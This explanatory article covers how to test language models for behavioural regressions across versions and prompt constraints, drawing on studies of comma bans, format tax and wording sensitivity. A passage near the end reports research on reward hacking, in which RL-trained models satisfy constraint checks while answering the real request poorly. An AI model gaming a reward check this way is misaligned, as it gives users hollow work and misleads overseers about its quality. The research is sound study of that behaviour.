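# Detecting behavioural regressions in language models across prompt constraints and versions

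## What counts as a behavioural regression

A language model has a behavioural regression when its behaviour on some kind of input is systematically worse than a stated baseline. *One Token Away from Collapse* (Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a freely downloadable model from Meta, answered a question with 685 tokens of structured text (a token is a word or a piece of one). When the researchers added "Do not use any commas in your response", it answered the same question with a flat summary of 297 tokens.

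Only the prompt differed between those two answers. More often, "regression" means that a new version does something worse than the version it replaces, which can happen even when the model improves overall. In July 2023, when users were complaining about GPT-4, OpenAI employees wrote that most metrics had improved but that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

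### Baseline, inputs and measure

A claim that a model has regressed compares two scores. It means little without a stated baseline, population of inputs and measure, because changing any of these can reverse the conclusion.

Whether a model's behaviour has regressed depends on the baseline version. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3 kept all of the short tests that programmers write into the documentation of Python code, Haiku 3.5 kept none, and Haiku 4.5 kept all of them again. On this measure, Haiku 4.5 is a great improvement over Haiku 3.5 but no different from Haiku 3.

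Whether an update counts as a regression also depends on the inputs. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) had several OpenAI models label online comments as toxic or non-toxic. Moving from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 lowered accuracy by an average of 16.8 percentage points on discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. On a general collection of internet comments, the same update raised accuracy by 11.8 points.

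The measure may be the score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) or the verdict of a judge, a second language model that grades the first one's answers. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a 2023 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, discusses a case where the result depended heavily on the scoring rule. Researchers had found that GPT-4's June 2023 version scored lower at writing code than the March version. They counted an answer as good only if all of it would run as a program, and the June version had started adding other text to its code. They did not check whether the code was correct, so the lower score does not show whether the model got worse at programming.

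The word "systematic" in the definition rules out a single changed answer. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define a negative flip as an item that the old model gets right and the new model gets wrong. Writing c = 1 for a correct answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, the negative flip rate is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model loses:

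NFR = Pr[c_new = 0 | c_old = 1]

Suppose the old model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one answers 850. The new model may have gained 50 correct answers and lost none, or it may have gained 130 and lost 80, which is a negative flip rate of 10% of the old model's correct answers. The new model's average score is the same in both cases. Whether the 80 losses are a behavioural regression depends on what they have in common. If they are scattered across the test, random variation between runs may explain many of them. If most of them concern tax law, the new model is worse for people who ask about tax law.

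In practice, losses cluster. In Ma and colleagues' GitHub data, toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the set but accounted for 90% of the flips from right to wrong. A slice is a subset of items that share a property, such as toxicity, and that the tester scores separately.

### Across versions and across conditions

Write S(m, c) for the average score of model version m under condition c, on a fixed set of tasks. The condition is everything the tester holds fixed apart from the model and the task: added instructions, output format, system prompt, settings. A regression across versions is a fall from S(old, c) to S(new, c), with the same prompt and a different model. A regression across conditions keeps the model and changes the prompt. Where the new prompt restricts how the model may answer without changing the question, as the comma ban does, the loss is the constraint cost:

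constraint cost = S(m, no constraint) − S(m, constraint)

The effect of a version update can depend on the prompt. Ma and colleagues compared the March and June 2023 versions of gpt-3.5-turbo on the general internet comments. With a bare instruction to classify the text, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 67.1%. With the same instruction followed by two worked examples, it rose from 73.3% to 77.4%. The bare instruction was the better of these two prompts in March and the worse one in June. A developer who tested the update with only one of them would have missed either the drop or the gain.

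### Where a change can enter

What users call "the model" has several layers. The lowest layer is the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training on a large body of text to predict the next token produces a base model, which continues text but does not hold a conversation. Instruction tuning trains the base model further on requests and good responses, often along with training on preferences between answers, to produce the assistant that most people use. A snapshot is one fixed set of weights, which the developer names by version or date.

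For each possible next token i, the model computes a number z_i. Software turns these numbers into probabilities and draws a token:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here T is the sampling temperature. When T is near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable token. At higher values it picks less probable tokens more often, so the same prompt produces different answers on different runs. Potraghloo and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and drew three answers for each prompt. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a setting often labelled "effort" controls how much.

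Few people run the weights themselves. They use an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another, and the provider serves the model at an endpoint, the address to which those requests go. The application's developer usually adds a system prompt: standing instructions that take priority over the user's own message. Around all this sits the harness, the software that supplies the system prompt, memory, tools and settings. Each layer is a place where behaviour can change:

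- The weights. Every retrained or newly tuned version brings new ones.
- Numerical precision. A provider can store the same weights with fewer digits, a step known as quantization, which saves memory and shifts every z_i slightly. *Alteron* (2026) presents a testing tool and a pilot on text classifiers, covering retraining, quantization and distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one). The tool flagged 16 regressions, and only one came from quantization. A classifier outputs a single label, though. In a long answer, one different token near the start can redirect everything after it.
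- The serving software. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that the weights behind a model's name stay fixed, and warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change and occasionally alter behaviour a little. The route into a model can matter too. The researchers behind *OpenAI Responses API changes models’ behavior* got substantially different behaviour from the same models through two OpenAI interfaces, a problem they suspect, without having verified it, is limited to models that customers have fine-tuned.
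- The link between a name and a model. Google's documentation offers gemini-3.5-flash as its example of a stable name. Since 8 October 2026, according to Google's change log, requests to that name go to Gemini 3.6 Flash. OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026 and kept the name, telling users in OpenAI's *Model release notes* to expect a more measured tone.
- The system prompt, the harness and the default settings. In spring 2026 Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code, its programming assistant, to one change of each kind, as Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains, while the API underneath was unaffected.

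An answer depends on all of these layers, as well as on the user's wording and random sampling. The user sees only the answer, so a worse system prompt and a weaker model can look the same. The effects of several changes can also be hard to separate. The three changes in Claude Code, for example, reached different users at different times, and Anthropic writes that their combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. A gain in one layer can even hide a loss in another.

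A test result therefore applies to the combination that the tester ran. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explicitly says that evaluating an agent, a model that uses tools over many steps, means evaluating the harness and the model together. OpenAI's developer guide recommends that developers keep production applications on a named snapshot and build tests for when they upgrade. Staying on one snapshot holds the first item in the list above constant, but most of the others can still change.

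### Distinctions that a test has to respect

A model's behaviour can change without getting worse. In 2023, researchers asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. All of them were, and the June version scored far lower than the March version. Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the test with 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". In most cases neither version did the divisions needed to check. The usual guess had changed, but both versions were poor at testing whether a number is prime. Even a neutral change can break a product built around the old behaviour, and its developers would count that as a regression because they judge the model by whether their product works.

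A model can obey a constraint and still answer poorly. Benchmarks of instruction following typically check only obedience, such as whether the model avoided commas or kept to the format. Potraghloo and colleagues found that models satisfied most of the constraints more than 90% of the time, and that the answers that became shorter had mostly followed the rule. A model could also ignore a ban on commas and write a full answer. One score cannot capture both obedience and answer quality, so a test of constraints needs to score them separately.

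Evaluators can also easily mistake an ability that a model no longer uses for one that it has lost. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, models acquire their capabilities mostly in pretraining, and later tuning can bring out or suppress them. Potraghloo and colleagues tested for this by letting the model answer freely and then asking it to rewrite its answer under a constraint. Across two constraints, Llama's answers kept 49% of their normal length when the constraint came with the question and 96% when the model rewrote a finished draft. So Llama could write at length without commas, but didn't when given that constraint from the start.

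The same experiment on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba, gave a less clear result. Under the comma ban, rewriting a draft raised its answers from 9% of normal length to 40%, and the researchers acknowledge that some real inability is involved. These figures count only words, and the draft already contains the content, so the recovery is better evidence that a model can phrase an answer under a constraint than that it can think under one.

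One good answer under some prompt is fair evidence that a model still has an ability, at least where guessing is unlikely to succeed, but even a hundred bad answers don't rule out that another prompt would have worked. Tests measure behaviour, so concluding that a model has lost an ability is an inference that needs a serious attempt to elicit the ability by other means. Users may not care much about this distinction, since they can't use the ability until somebody finds a prompt that works.

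A model's disposition can also shift while its skills stay the same. It may flatter users more, refuse less often or give longer answers. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4, 4.1 and 4.5) left out the tests embedded in Rust code, while Opus 4.6 kept all 28. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* notes that all four could write correct Rust. Some shifts have both benefits and drawbacks. Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as wordier than its predecessor, which makes it better on hard problems but increases the number of tokens it produces.

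A habit usually has no right answer on a single item, so the tester has to measure how often it appears and specify how often it should. Refusing less often is better on harmless requests but worse on dangerous ones, so the average refusal rate across both could stay flat while the model got worse on each. Anthropic therefore advises testing both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not.

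### Why ordinary regression tests do not carry over

A software regression test usually runs a program on a fixed input and compares the output with the expected one, and a single mismatch points to a bug. Almost every language model update would fail under this rule. In Ma and colleagues' study, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong when the model changed, and 87.9% of the updates that raised overall accuracy still broke at least one answer that had been correct. They argue for testing slices, or subsets of the data, and failing a test only when a slice's score changes by more than a set threshold. They also want developers to track prompt versions along with model versions, and to allow for outputs that vary between runs, which can happen even at temperature zero.

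Longer outputs shouldn't be tested for identical wording, because two good explanations of the same thing rarely match word for word. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Mullen and Gunderman (2026) check actions instead of text. One of their tests asks an agent about the weather in Mountain View, California, and passes if the agent ran a web search, regardless of what it then wrote. Because results vary between runs, they prefer to track pass rates across batches of runs instead of blocking a code change after one failure.

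*Alteron* retains part of the older method. It keeps a fixed test set, uses a digital fingerprint to verify that nobody has altered it, stores each version's outputs, and flags a regression when the change in a score crosses a preset limit. The right limit depends on how the model is used. A loss of two points might be tolerable in film recommendations but unacceptable in advice about drug doses.

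## Designing a test that crosses versions with prompt conditions

A crossed test runs every version of a model on every task under every prompt condition. Comparing two versions under a single prompt gives little evidence of how they differ under other prompts, and the effect of an update can't be measured by testing only one version. For example, the effect of the gpt-3.5-turbo update depended on the prompt, so describing it requires results from all four combinations of version and prompt.

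### Building the grid

The tester first chooses one set of tasks to use in every cell (one version under one condition). The constraint must leave each task solvable and its correct answer unchanged; otherwise, a lower score may only reflect a harder task. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, ensured this by keeping only tasks that a model had already solved and adding constraints that its successful answer already met. That works well for studying one model, but in a comparison of versions it would give each version its own list of tasks, so the difference between their scores would mean little.

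The next step is to choose the prompt conditions. One should be the plain task, since measuring how much a constraint lowers the score requires an unconstrained score. Every other condition should differ from another in only one respect. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) designed their study of output formats this way in *The Format Tax*. They asked models for answers in formats such as JSON and XML, both with and without a decoder that blocks any token the format's grammar forbids. The prompt is the same in both conditions, so the difference in score between them is the effect of the blocking. The difference between a free-form answer and a formatted answer without blocking is the effect of requesting the format.

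The tester then runs the grid, holding everything else fixed. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a study of how the harness affects five recent models, used dated snapshots where a model's name could later refer to a different version, and left reasoning off in every cell. Google's preview model could not be pinned this way, which the paper lists as a risk to reproducibility. Running the old and new versions over the same days in mixed order also helps, so that a change in the serving software isn't mistaken for a difference between versions.

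The last step is to compare the results task by task. In a four-cell test, every task has four results, and the most informative tasks are those that the old version solves under both conditions and the new version solves only without the constraint. Reading the answers to those tasks can reveal what went wrong, but this requires keeping the individual results. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions about truthfulness, fairness and safety to 12 openly available models but kept only counts of correct answers, so they could not see which questions' results had changed.

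### A worked example with four cells

Take an invented example, with scores out of 100:

| | No constraint | Constraint | Average | Constraint cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80 | 76 | 78 | 4 |
| New version | 86 | 74 | 80 | 12 |
| Change | +6 | −2 | +2 | +8 |

The average score rises by 2 points and the unconstrained score by 6, so the update would look like an improvement on either figure alone. But the score for users whose prompts include the constraint falls by 2 points, and the gap between the unconstrained and constrained scores triples.

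The average in the table assumes that half of all requests include the constraint. If the share is w, the update changes the average score by

6(1 − w) − 2w = 6 − 8w

which is negative once more than three quarters of requests include it. For a company that puts the constraint in its system prompt, w is 1 and the update is a loss.

The difference of differences measures how much the effect of the update depends on the constraint:

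D = [S(new, constraint) − S(old, constraint)] − [S(new, no constraint) − S(old, no constraint)]

Here D = (74 − 76) − (86 − 80) = −8. Equivalently, the constraint lowers the old version's score by 4 and the new version's by 12, and 4 − 12 = −8.

A value of −8 means that, on these tasks, the update was 8 points less favourable to constrained prompts than to unconstrained ones. It does not necessarily mean that constrained users are worse off. If the new version had scored 94 and 82, constrained users would have gained 6 points and D would still be −8. Testers should therefore report all four scores with D. They also cannot tell from D whether the difference came from the weights or from something else that changed along with them. D is noisier than a comparison of two scores because it combines four.

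D also depends on the scale. Suppose a constraint lowers an old version's pass rate from 50% to 40% and a new version's from 90% to 80%. Both drop by 10 points, so D is zero. But the constraint raises the old version's failures by a fifth and doubles the new version's.

In real cases, the change between versions can differ far more from one prompt condition to another. Lee and colleagues tested two generations of a small OpenAI model, gpt-5-nano and gpt-5.4-nano, on 500 competition mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 88.2% to 88.9% with free-form answers but fell from 86.7% to 29.5% with XML and an enforced grammar, so D was about −58 points. The newer model often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" without doing the calculation.

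The other conditions in the grid helped narrow down the cause. The newer model lost an average of only 2.7 points when asked for XML without an enforced grammar, and it lost none with enforced JSON. Lee and colleagues think OpenAI probably optimized the model's structured output for JSON, and that this training did not carry over to other grammars. A developer who tested only free-form answers and JSON would have seen no reason to hold back the upgrade.

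### Controls

A constraint restricts what the model may write, but it also lengthens the prompt and gives the model another instruction to attend to. Extra control conditions separate these effects.

To check whether length alone lowers the score, the tester rewrites the plain task to match the length of the constrained prompt without adding any requirements. Qi and colleagues did this for mathematics problems that six models had already solved, so the reference score was 100%. The models scored between 92.6% and 97.9% on the longer paraphrases and between 86.5% and 91.3% with constraints. In four of the six models, the paraphrase alone accounts for more than half of the loss, so the figures don't support Qi and colleagues' claim that the effect of length is negligible. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, lost 9.7 points with the constraints and 6.8 with the paraphrase.

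Some of those 6.8 points may not be due to length. When a test keeps only problems that a model has already solved once, the model's score on a second attempt can only stay the same or fall. Whatever the cause, the lengthened paraphrase is a fairer baseline than 100%, and the constraints lower this model's score by 2.9 points relative to it.

A placebo is an added instruction that is meant to be harmless, used to test whether any extra instruction would have lowered the score. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses something similar. It takes requests such as one for a blog post of at least 400 words, adds a compatible instruction to separate the paragraphs with blank lines, and scores only the original requirement. If banning commas lowers the score no more than a placebo does, the drop is probably not specific to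 the comma ban. A placebo can also lower the score, so its effect needs to be measured against the task with no added instruction.

Putting the constraint before the task in one condition and after it in another shows whether order matters. In Qi and colleagues' test, order changed the scores of four of the six models by 2 points or less. But putting the constraint first lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score by a further 6 points and raised OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B's by 3.5. A version test with only one placement could mistake a change in the effect of order for a change in how much the constraint lowers scores. Instructions meant to help can also lower scores. A template that told models to think first and then meet the constraint reduced GLM-Z1-32B's score from 89.9% to 77.9%.

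Comparing an instruction-tuned model with its base model tests whether a constraint makes good writing harder for any language model. Potraghloo and colleagues gave the same word and punctuation bans to three base models and their tuned counterparts. A judge rated the tuned Qwen model's answers 48% less comprehensive under the bans and the base model's answers 7% more comprehensive, which suggests that tuning introduced the weakness. The difference was much smaller for Mistral, at 17% less for the tuned model and 11% less for the base model.

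The base models' unconstrained answers also scored lower, at about 6 out of 10 against 8 or 9, so their scores had less room to fall. The tester also has to check that the base models obeyed the bans. Outsiders can rarely run this control on closed models, because developers seldom offer the base version.

Running the grid with reasoning on and off helps to show whether a constraint interferes with solving the problem or only with writing up the answer. Without a separate reasoning phase, the model has to work out the problem in the same text that must obey the constraint. The baseline has to use the same reasoning setting, so Lee and colleagues compared formatted answers after reasoning with free-form answers after reasoning. On mathematics, asking for a format lowered Qwen3-8B's score by about 8 points with reasoning off but did not lower it with reasoning on. Setting the reasoning level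 explicitly also prevents a change in the default from affecting a version comparison.

### Why one wording is not enough

Another control is to write the same prompt in several ways. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only details of layout, such as capital letters, spacing and the separator between a label and its text. The accuracy of Llama-2-13B varied by as much as 76 points between equivalent layouts. Across 53 tasks and several models, the median gap between the best and worst of ten layouts was 7.5 points.

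A layout that suited one model often did not suit another, which is the more serious finding for version testing. When either Llama-2-13B or Llama-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least 2 points under a different layout. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) found similar reversals with paraphrases across 20 models and 39 tasks. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by an average of 28% and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. So a test with one wording partly measures how well that wording suits each version.

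Those models are old, and rigid scoring probably exaggerated some of the differences. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried 12 prompt templates on seven newer models. With conventional automatic scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge decided whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

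This explanation does not work for the results in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, where Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models for answers of an exact length and counted the words with a program. They tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In a comparison of nine of them, compliance was 54.9% with "Answer using exactly N words", 48.2% with a longer sentence that made the same demand, and 36.7% when the number came later in the sentence. With "Use no word count except N", 24.1% of model pairs changed order relative to the plain wording, and Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from first place to fifth. Each wording that five human annotators checked got at least 90% agreement that it required exactly N words.

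Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary length, position and negative phrasing in every combination, so their results do not isolate what makes a wording difficult. No wording always did worst. "Avoid" lowered compliance with word counts but raised compliance with strict JSON.

In other settings, wording matters much less. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) paraphrased 262 dilemmas about whether to attend first to a living being or to an object, and found no reliable shift in four models' choices. Current models' choices and factual answers may therefore be fairly robust to rephrasing, while their obedience to strict instructions is not. Testing several wordings is most worthwhile for constraint tests because they depend on strict instructions.

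The paraphrases need checking. Mizrahi and colleagues had people review machine-written paraphrases and found that about 10% were faulty for one benchmark and 16% for another. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* gave the rewriting model a list of details to preserve and had two other models judge every rewrite. The study dropped any rewrite that either judge objected to, without looking at how the tested models answered it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds that variants should share the same answer format, reasoning level and scoring method. Otherwise the comparison mixes differences in wording with differences in the test.

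Running one wording many times does not solve the problem. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on language models as raters, separates the error that comes from wording from the error that comes from repeated runs. In a simplified form, with n_w wordings and n_r runs of each:

error variance = σ²_wording / n_w + σ²_run / (n_w × n_r)

For a fixed number of answers, adding wordings is usually better than adding runs, because more wordings shrink both terms while more runs shrink only the second.

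How to summarize the results depends on who will use them. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that a model's developer look at performance across many wordings, and that someone building a product compare models using each model's best wording. A team that has settled on a prompt mainly needs to know whether that prompt still works. A provider cannot choose its users' words, so it should look at average and worst performance across wordings, both of which Zhan and colleagues recommend reporting.

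Another option is to count a task as solved only if the model passes every variant. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts in Dong and colleagues' test, but only about 78% when it had to pass all ten variants of each. A drop like this can occur even if wording makes no difference. A model that failed each prompt independently 4.1% of the time would pass all ten variants on only 66% of tasks.

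### Choosing conditions

Diagnostic conditions, such as a ban on a letter or a common word, are useful because they should not affect the quality of an answer. An answer without commas can contain as much information as one with them, so a drop in quality under such a ban is hard to attribute to the task. A program can also easily check whether the model obeyed. However, deployed models are rarely forbidden to use a word like "the".

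Potraghloo and colleagues therefore also tested instructions that companies might really use: a professional tone, no opening pleasantries, cautious legal phrasing and plain language. But a realistic instruction can legitimately change the content of an answer. A plain-language explanation may leave out technical detail that the reader would not follow, and the researchers mark that condition as partly confounded. Length limits raise the same problem. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), one condition requires a mathematical solution in under 50 words. A model should be marked down there for a wrong result but not for writing less.

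Where possible, a deployment condition should use the product's actual prompt. *Augur* (2026), which describes a tool for rehearsing reactions to product and policy changes, reports that a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B was right in 8 of 11 cases (73%) with the deployed prompt and in none with a generic one. The sample is small, but the reason for the difference is clear. Under the generic prompt, the models proposed actions outside the five that the system accepts. A test with only the generic prompt would have made the best of the three models look like the worst.

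Most developers can sensibly build the test around their own production prompt, run with and without its constraints. A few diagnostic bans can also give early warning of weaknesses that the current prompt doesn't expose.

### Keeping the number of cells down

Crossing versions with prompt conditions quickly multiplies the number of evaluations. Fan and colleagues tested three generations of each of four model families on five benchmarks with three prompt templates, which made 180 evaluations and about 36,000 answers. They averaged across the three templates in their main results, so an update that helped under one template and hurt under another could look like no change.

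With k instructions that can each be on or off, there are 2^k possible prompts. Six instructions and two versions make 128 cells, or 76,800 answers for 200 tasks with three runs each. Screening one instruction at a time needs only the plain prompt and six prompts with one instruction each, which makes 14 cells and 8,400 answers. If two instructions look suspicious, crossing them adds only one prompt, with both switched on, and therefore two cells.

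Testers can screen settings in the same way. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) varied one sampling setting at a time on four models, and scores on two benchmarks moved by no more than 1.6 points. Changing the reasoning level moved GPT 5.4's score on one benchmark by 2.2 points, more than its variation between runs would explain. A tester with these results could fix the sampling settings and keep the reasoning level in the grid.

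It is important to screen prompt conditions on both versions. Enforced XML lowered the score of the old model, gpt-5-nano, by only 1.5 points, so a team that screened that model alone would have dropped the condition that broke the new one.

Screening one factor at a time can also miss interactions between factors. *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026) found that asking for advanced vocabulary and complex syntax together added about 1.1 fewer words than the sum of their separate effects. That interaction is small, but two instructions that are harmless separately could still conflict badly. The tester can check for this by adding one prompt with every instruction switched on. If performance drops by much more than the sum of the separate drops, some of the instructions are interacting and the tester should cross more of them. This check can miss interactions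 in opposite directions, because they can cancel out.

Testing in stages can save more cells, but reusing earlier results can bias the comparison. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) first compared three prompts on two systems, using 180 outputs. It then kept the existing outputs for the most stable prompt and added 30 new ones from a third system. This plan required 210 outputs, whereas crossing all three prompts with all three systems would have taken 270. However, the chosen prompt probably looked most stable on the first two systems partly by chance, and the third system's new outputs had no such advantage. Similarly, a condition flagged for a large drop in an initial screen will often show a smaller drop on a second run. Testers should therefore generate new answers for the flagged cells before concluding that the model has regressed.

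## How banning words or styles shortens and thins answers

Instructions that restrict a model's wording or style can make its answers shorter and less thorough, even when they set no limit on length. Potraghloo and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. When they banned commas, the average answer from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became 57% shorter. They attribute the shortening to instruction tuning and argue that the model could write a full answer under the ban but plans a short one. They show convincingly that the answers get worse, but their evidence for the cause is weaker.

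### The bans and the losses

The researchers wrote 40 questions that call for long answers, such as "Explain gradient descent in simple terms", and added one of eight instructions to each. Six instructions each banned one thing: commas, colons, semicolons, lists, the word "the", or a group of connecting words that includes "however" and "therefore". The other two banned commas together with either colons or lists. The three models they studied most closely, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, answered every question three times under each instruction and three times without one, which gave 1,080 answers per model.

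A judge then compared an answer written under a ban with an unrestricted answer to the same question, in random order, and rated both for comprehensiveness from 1 to 10. Rating answers one at a time detected much less of the loss. The percentage losses measure the drop in average rating, not the amount of content lost. Llama's average, for example, fell 26%, from 8.89 to 6.59.

All seven instruction-tuned models in the study gave less comprehensive answers. The reported losses range from 14% for Mistral, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, to 48% for Qwen, as judged by the larger GPT-4o. With GPT-4o alone, the range is 17% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a judge from a different developer, ranked Mistral, Llama and Qwen in the same order, with losses of 18% for Mistral and 28% for Llama, so the result does not depend on one company's judges.

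GPT-4o-mini also took the test itself. The table shows the percentage change in comprehensiveness for four of the models, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Instruction | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commas | −23.5 | −31.0 | −42.1 | −71.0 |
| No colons | −17.0 | −28.3 | −30.4 | −44.3 |
| No semicolons | −12.8 | −25.6 | −32.6 | −41.5 |
| No lists | −2.8 | −16.8 | −15.4 | −18.4 |
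| No "the" | −20.4 | −24.2 | −32.0 | −50.7 |
| No connecting words | −16.0 | −22.5 | −27.2 | −36.5 |
| No commas or colons | −35.1 | −31.7 | −41.2 | −71.1 |
| No commas or lists | −10.9 | −26.6 | −26.7 | −51.0 |
| All eight | −17.4 | −25.9 | −31.0 | −48.1 |

Among the single bans, banning commas did the most damage in every model and banning lists did the least. Potraghloo and colleagues think that tuning teaches models a narrow set of templates for good answers. In their view, when a ban rules out a common feature the templates rely on, the model has no other way to write a thorough answer and writes a minimal one instead.

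Some of the results fit this explanation poorly. Most answers need few semicolons, so a model could usually obey a ban on them by writing almost the same answer. Yet that ban lowered Llama's and GPT-4o-mini's ratings slightly more than the ban on "the" did. Llama also kept using colons in about a third of its answers under the colon ban, and its rating still fell by 28%.

In all four models, banning commas and lists together did less damage than banning commas alone. This is probably because the list ban ends with "Write only in flowing prose paragraphs", which tells the model what to write as well as what to avoid. So the models may be responding partly to what an instruction suggests about the kind of answer the user wants. A placebo instruction would help to test this, but the study did not include one.

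Larger models did not consistently lose less. A Llama model with 70 billion weights lost more than the one with 8 billion, perhaps because its unrestricted answers were better, leaving more room for decline. But the newer and larger Qwen3-30B lost 38%, less than Qwen-2.5-7B. Commercial training did not prevent GPT-4o-mini's answers from shrinking from 472 words to 216, although Lee and colleagues found that commercial models mostly withstand requests for formats such as JSON.

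The losses were somewhat smaller on questions the researchers had not written. They tried three of the bans (commas, lists and "the") on MT-Bench, a standard set of 80 questions in eight categories. Qwen lost 40.5% and Llama 17.2%. With the same bans and judge, the losses on the original questions were about 47% and 24%. The only category without a loss was mathematics for Llama, whose answers there were already short.

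### What the shorter answers leave out

Judges may prefer long answers, so the researchers also checked directly for lost content. For eight questions per model, GPT-4o listed 11 to 20 factual claims from the unrestricted answer, then checked whether the restricted answer conveyed each one, even in different words. Across 192 pairs, the restricted answers conveyed 49.8% of the claims and were 49.0% as long. The researchers conclude that the restricted answers lost content as well as words.

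However, the study did not run the same check on a second unrestricted answer. Two answers sampled at temperature 0.7 will often contain different examples and details, so some of the first answer's claims would be missing from the second even without a ban. This share could be large, judging by the study's own figures. When Mistral could not use lists, its answers were slightly longer than normal and GPT-4o rated them almost as comprehensive, but they contained only 59% of the original claims.

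Llama's results raise the same doubt. Its answers kept 92% of their length under the list ban and 49% under the ban on "the", but they kept about 60% of the claims under both.

Potraghloo and colleagues take the list-ban figures as evidence that an answer can lose content without getting shorter. They may be right, but ordinary variation between answers would produce the same pattern. They already had three unrestricted answers to each question and could easily have checked for this by comparing those answers with one another.

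The claim count is more convincing for Qwen. Its answers kept 56% of the claims under the list ban but only 34% under the comma ban, which shortened the answers to about a tenth of their normal length. The count excludes any new claims in the restricted answer, but an answer that short has little room for them.

The researchers also recruited ten people with graduate-level education in science and technical fields to rate 320 pairs of answers for each of the three models. The raters did not know that any of the prompts had restrictions. They judged the answers on four criteria about information (coverage of key ideas, comprehensiveness, correctness and helpfulness) and two about presentation (conciseness and readability). If the bans had only made the answers plainer, the presentation scores should have fallen most.

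Information scores fell by 16% to 44% and presentation scores by 7% to 29%. Within each model, information fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as presentation. These ratios are slightly high because the information average leaves out correctness, which fell less than the other three criteria. Including it lowers the range to between 1.3 and 2.0.

The two groups of criteria also overlap. Under the instructions, a short answer with little content counted as "empty, not concise", so lost information could lower the conciseness score too. Still, the human ratings confirm the main result. People found Llama's restricted answers 27% less comprehensive and Qwen's 47%, close to GPT-4o's figures of 26% and 48%.

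### Whether tuning causes the loss

Base models lost less than tuned ones on average, although the difference was small for Mistral. Llama's base version lost 8%, while its tuned version lost 26%. The judge preferred the unrestricted answer in 45% to 59% of pairs across the three base models, compared with 78% to nearly 100% for the tuned versions. Some bans helped. For example, banning commas and lists together raised the rating of Qwen's base model by 28%, possibly because base models often ramble and the instruction made their answers more focused.

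The ban on "the" is an exception to the averages. Under it, Llama's base model lost 23% and its tuned model lost 24%, while Mistral's base model lost slightly more than its tuned one. With 40 pairs per ban these figures are noisy, but they do not suggest that tuning created the weakness in those two cases. The researchers also do not report how often the base models obeyed the bans, and a ban that a model ignores should not make its answer worse. The evidence that tuning creates the weakness is therefore strong for Qwen, moderate for Llama and weak for Mistral.

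Comparing the same model before and after a single stage of training gives more direct evidence. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, studied three pairs of models from the openly available OLMo 3 family. The later model in each pair had gone through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards output that passes checks, including whether it obeys constraints such as using an exact number of numerals. In all three pairs, the later model obeyed more constraints but gave worse answers to the underlying requests.

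OLMo's reinforcement learning also covered other tasks, so the researchers ran their own training on constraints alone. Across five setups with small models, compliance rose from 27% to 45%, while the average quality rating fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. The training clearly caused this drop in quality. It rewarded only obeying the constraint, so a response that barely addressed the question could earn the full reward.

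Yoon and colleagues largely prevented this by changing the reward. Their method measures how probable a response is given the request without the constraint. The model earns a small bonus when it obeys a constraint with a response at least as probable as those it wrote under constraints before this training. It earns nothing for responses more probable than its earlier unconstrained ones, because otherwise it learns to repeat predictable phrases. With this reward, compliance still rose to 35% and quality stayed at 4.6.

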